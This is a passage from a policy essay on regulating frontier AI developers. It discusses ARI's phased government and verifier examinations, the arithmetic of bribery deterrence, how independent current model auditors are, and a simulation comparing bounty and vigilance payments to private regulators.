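Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would have the government regulate AI developers. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that developers know the most and should advise on the rules, but argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight can't write them. It notes that in the past two years Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each walked back or worked around their own safety commitments.

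ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* sets out three phases. Government staff would first examine every covered developer themselves, because no healthy market of private verifiers exists yet. Once there were enough accredited verifiers, each developer would choose one for each kind of risk, and the government would also examine the developer. In the last phase, a second verifier, assigned by the government, would take over most of the government's examinations. Officials would always do some examinations themselves, partly to check the verifiers' work and keep their own skills up to date.

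A second examiner makes a bribe much riskier. From the earlier condition, a deal with the first one fails if the chance of discovery is at least:

q = (T − R) / (L + T + F)

If T stays at $820 million and R at $31 million, but discovery would cost the developer another $820 million (F) and the examiner $1 billion (L), the chance of discovery has to be about 30%. That is higher than the 12% in the earlier example because the developer has much more to lose from an honest report. Occasional spot checks might not reach 30%, but a competent second examiner on every case probably could, as long as the developer hadn't bribed that examiner too.

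Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also called for a government regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, and for binding rules like those for cars, aeroplanes and drugs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). Such an agency could take a model out of use without the industry's permission and without losing its income. The columnist is sceptical, and argues that AI companies welcome regulation as long as they design it.

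Later events give some support to that suspicion. Khan describes a more recent proposal from Amodei as letting the companies police themselves. In Khan's account, the government would only grant an antitrust exemption, so that the companies could agree to slow down, and conduct diplomacy with China. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Anthropic also privately shared a draft bill with lawmakers. The draft would have let companies pay the evaluators who check their models, and critics thought its standard for blocking a dangerous model was too high for the government ever to meet. After the draft leaked, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it. This doesn't weaken the argument for an agency, but it's a reason to judge a company's position by the legal text it proposes as well as by its essays.

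Thomas replies that an agency is open to a different kind of influence. The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so a company that can't influence an examiner might try the White House instead. The president couldn't remove a self-regulatory body's board. Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give an agency the same expert staff and industry funding, but he doubts it would ever let civil servants earn $1 million a year. He also points out that technology companies already influence AI policy through lobbying that the public can't see.

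The two sides disagree mainly about whether industry or politicians are more likely to stop an examiner from doing the job honestly. Both dangers are real, and ARI and Thomas both propose to limit them by letting more than one organisation act against a developer. This probably matters more to deterrence than which organisation acts first.

### How independent are today's evaluators?

Outside evaluators already test some frontier models, but the developers largely set the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information. When a developer does share more, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Readers of the published report often can't tell whether someone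 softened or withheld a bad finding.

Evaluators are in a similar position to the Gujarat auditors before the reform, except that their clients control their access as well as their pay. This doesn't show that current evaluators have been dishonest, but we can't tell from their published findings how often they have held something back. The same problem arises with a self-regulatory body that exposes nobody.

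Brundage and colleagues propose four safeguards for auditors:

- Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with developers.
- Standard terms of engagement would stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor.
- People moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would have to wait for a cooling-off period.
- Auditors and policymakers would urgently look for ways of paying for audits that make auditors less dependent on the companies they check.

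The first three would limit influence without ending the dependence behind it. An auditor who discloses that a developer provides most of its income still needs that income. The fourth would address the dependence itself, but it's the least developed. The Gujarat reforms are one tested way to do this, though assigning auditors at random might be difficult at first in AI, where few organisations have the skills to audit a frontier developer.

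Brundage and colleagues also recommend an "auditor of auditors", similar to the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI or might sell audits, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the practical problems well, but their employers would benefit from a rule requiring more audits.

Even an honest auditor can miss a great deal. The paper describes four levels of assurance, the first of which matches the best current practice, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. The Council on Foreign Relations piece adds that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks, because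 developers keep changing their systems. A developer determined to hide something may therefore have little chance of being caught now, whoever pays the auditor.

Demand for auditors is about to grow anyway. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that an Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and that California will soon begin designating and overseeing organisations that verify AI risks.

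### Paying for vigilance

If reputation doesn't give a body enough reason to look for misconduct, a government could pay it to look. Bova, Di Stefano and Han compare two such payments in *Both eyes open*. A "bounty" pays a private regulator for each unsafe company it catches. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from any that fails to catch an unsafe company.

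In the model, every AI company must use a licensed private regulator. The regulator first chooses whether to be high or low quality. High quality costs the regulator 1 unit more and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while low quality catches nobody. Companies see the regulator's choice before deciding whether to be safe. They can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when the regulator is high quality.

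In the model, companies race to bring a new AI capability to market. In the main example, a company that skips precautions works one and a half times as fast as a safe one but has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. If it is caught, it has to slow to half the speed of a safe company. The researchers concentrate on what they call the dilemma zone, where society would be better off if every company were safe but competition leads them all to take the risk. They simulate 50 regulators and 50 companies that occasionally try something new and tend to copy whoever is doing better.

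With a government payment of 1.2, a regulator's average profit is:

| | Companies always safe | Companies always unsafe | Companies safe only under a high-quality regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty, high quality | −1 | −0.28 | −1 |
| Bounty, low quality | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vigilant payment, high quality | 0.2 | −0.57 | 0.2 |
| Vigilant payment, low quality | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows why the bounty fails. A good regulator deters companies from misbehaving, so it catches nobody and earns nothing, however large the bounty. In the simulation, regulators give up on quality and companies in the dilemma zone stay unsafe.

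With the vigilant payment, the high-quality regulator keeps its 1.2 and makes a profit of 0.2, while the low-quality one loses the payment. High-quality regulators become much more common, and companies are safer. The improvement isn't complete or permanent, as the first column shows. If companies become safe out of habit, a regulator can save money by slacking, and unsafe behaviour eventually returns.

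A bribe works like a bounty, since a body can collect it only after catching someone. A reputation for catching people creates a similar incentive, and the researchers warn against rating regulators on that basis. In Núñez's models, bribes encouraged vigilance when the body and the member chose at the same time, but discouraged it when the body had to choose first. Bova and his co-authors always have the regulator choose first. For AI, the body in effect chooses first if developers can tell how hard it is looking. A dozen large companies, some with employees on loan to the body, probably could.

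The vigilant payment has a demanding requirement, which is that the government must find out when a regulator has missed something. The model assumes that it always does. If the government notices only a fraction d of these failures, high quality pays only when:

payment × d > 1

A payment of 1.2 is then enough only if the government notices more than 83% of failures. If it notices only 10%, the payment must exceed 10. The researchers accept that the scheme needs a government that can monitor AI companies itself, so the scheme can't replace the government examiners that ARI wants.

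The model also leaves out bribery. A regulator paid for vigilance risks losing that payment if it hides a breach, but a developer facing an $820 million suspension could easily offer it more, so the payment is better at preventing laziness than corruption.

Bova and his co-authors prefer private regulators to direct government regulation because a government would slow companies even where society would rather accept the risk, while private regulators would stop investing there. But in their comparison, a government that detected unsafe companies equally often would end unsafe behaviour throughout the dilemma zone. They also find that the drawback of government regulation matters little once the harm to outsiders is large enough. For the catastrophic risks that the American proposals address, their results therefore weaken the argument for private regulators.

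The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the vigilant payment, because a verifier could lose its licence for missing inadequate safeguards. An auditor hired under the White House accord would face no such risk from the accord itself. But the bill still gives verifiers one strong reason to be lenient. Each very large developer would choose its own verifier, and there are so few of these developers that losing one client could put a verifier out of business.
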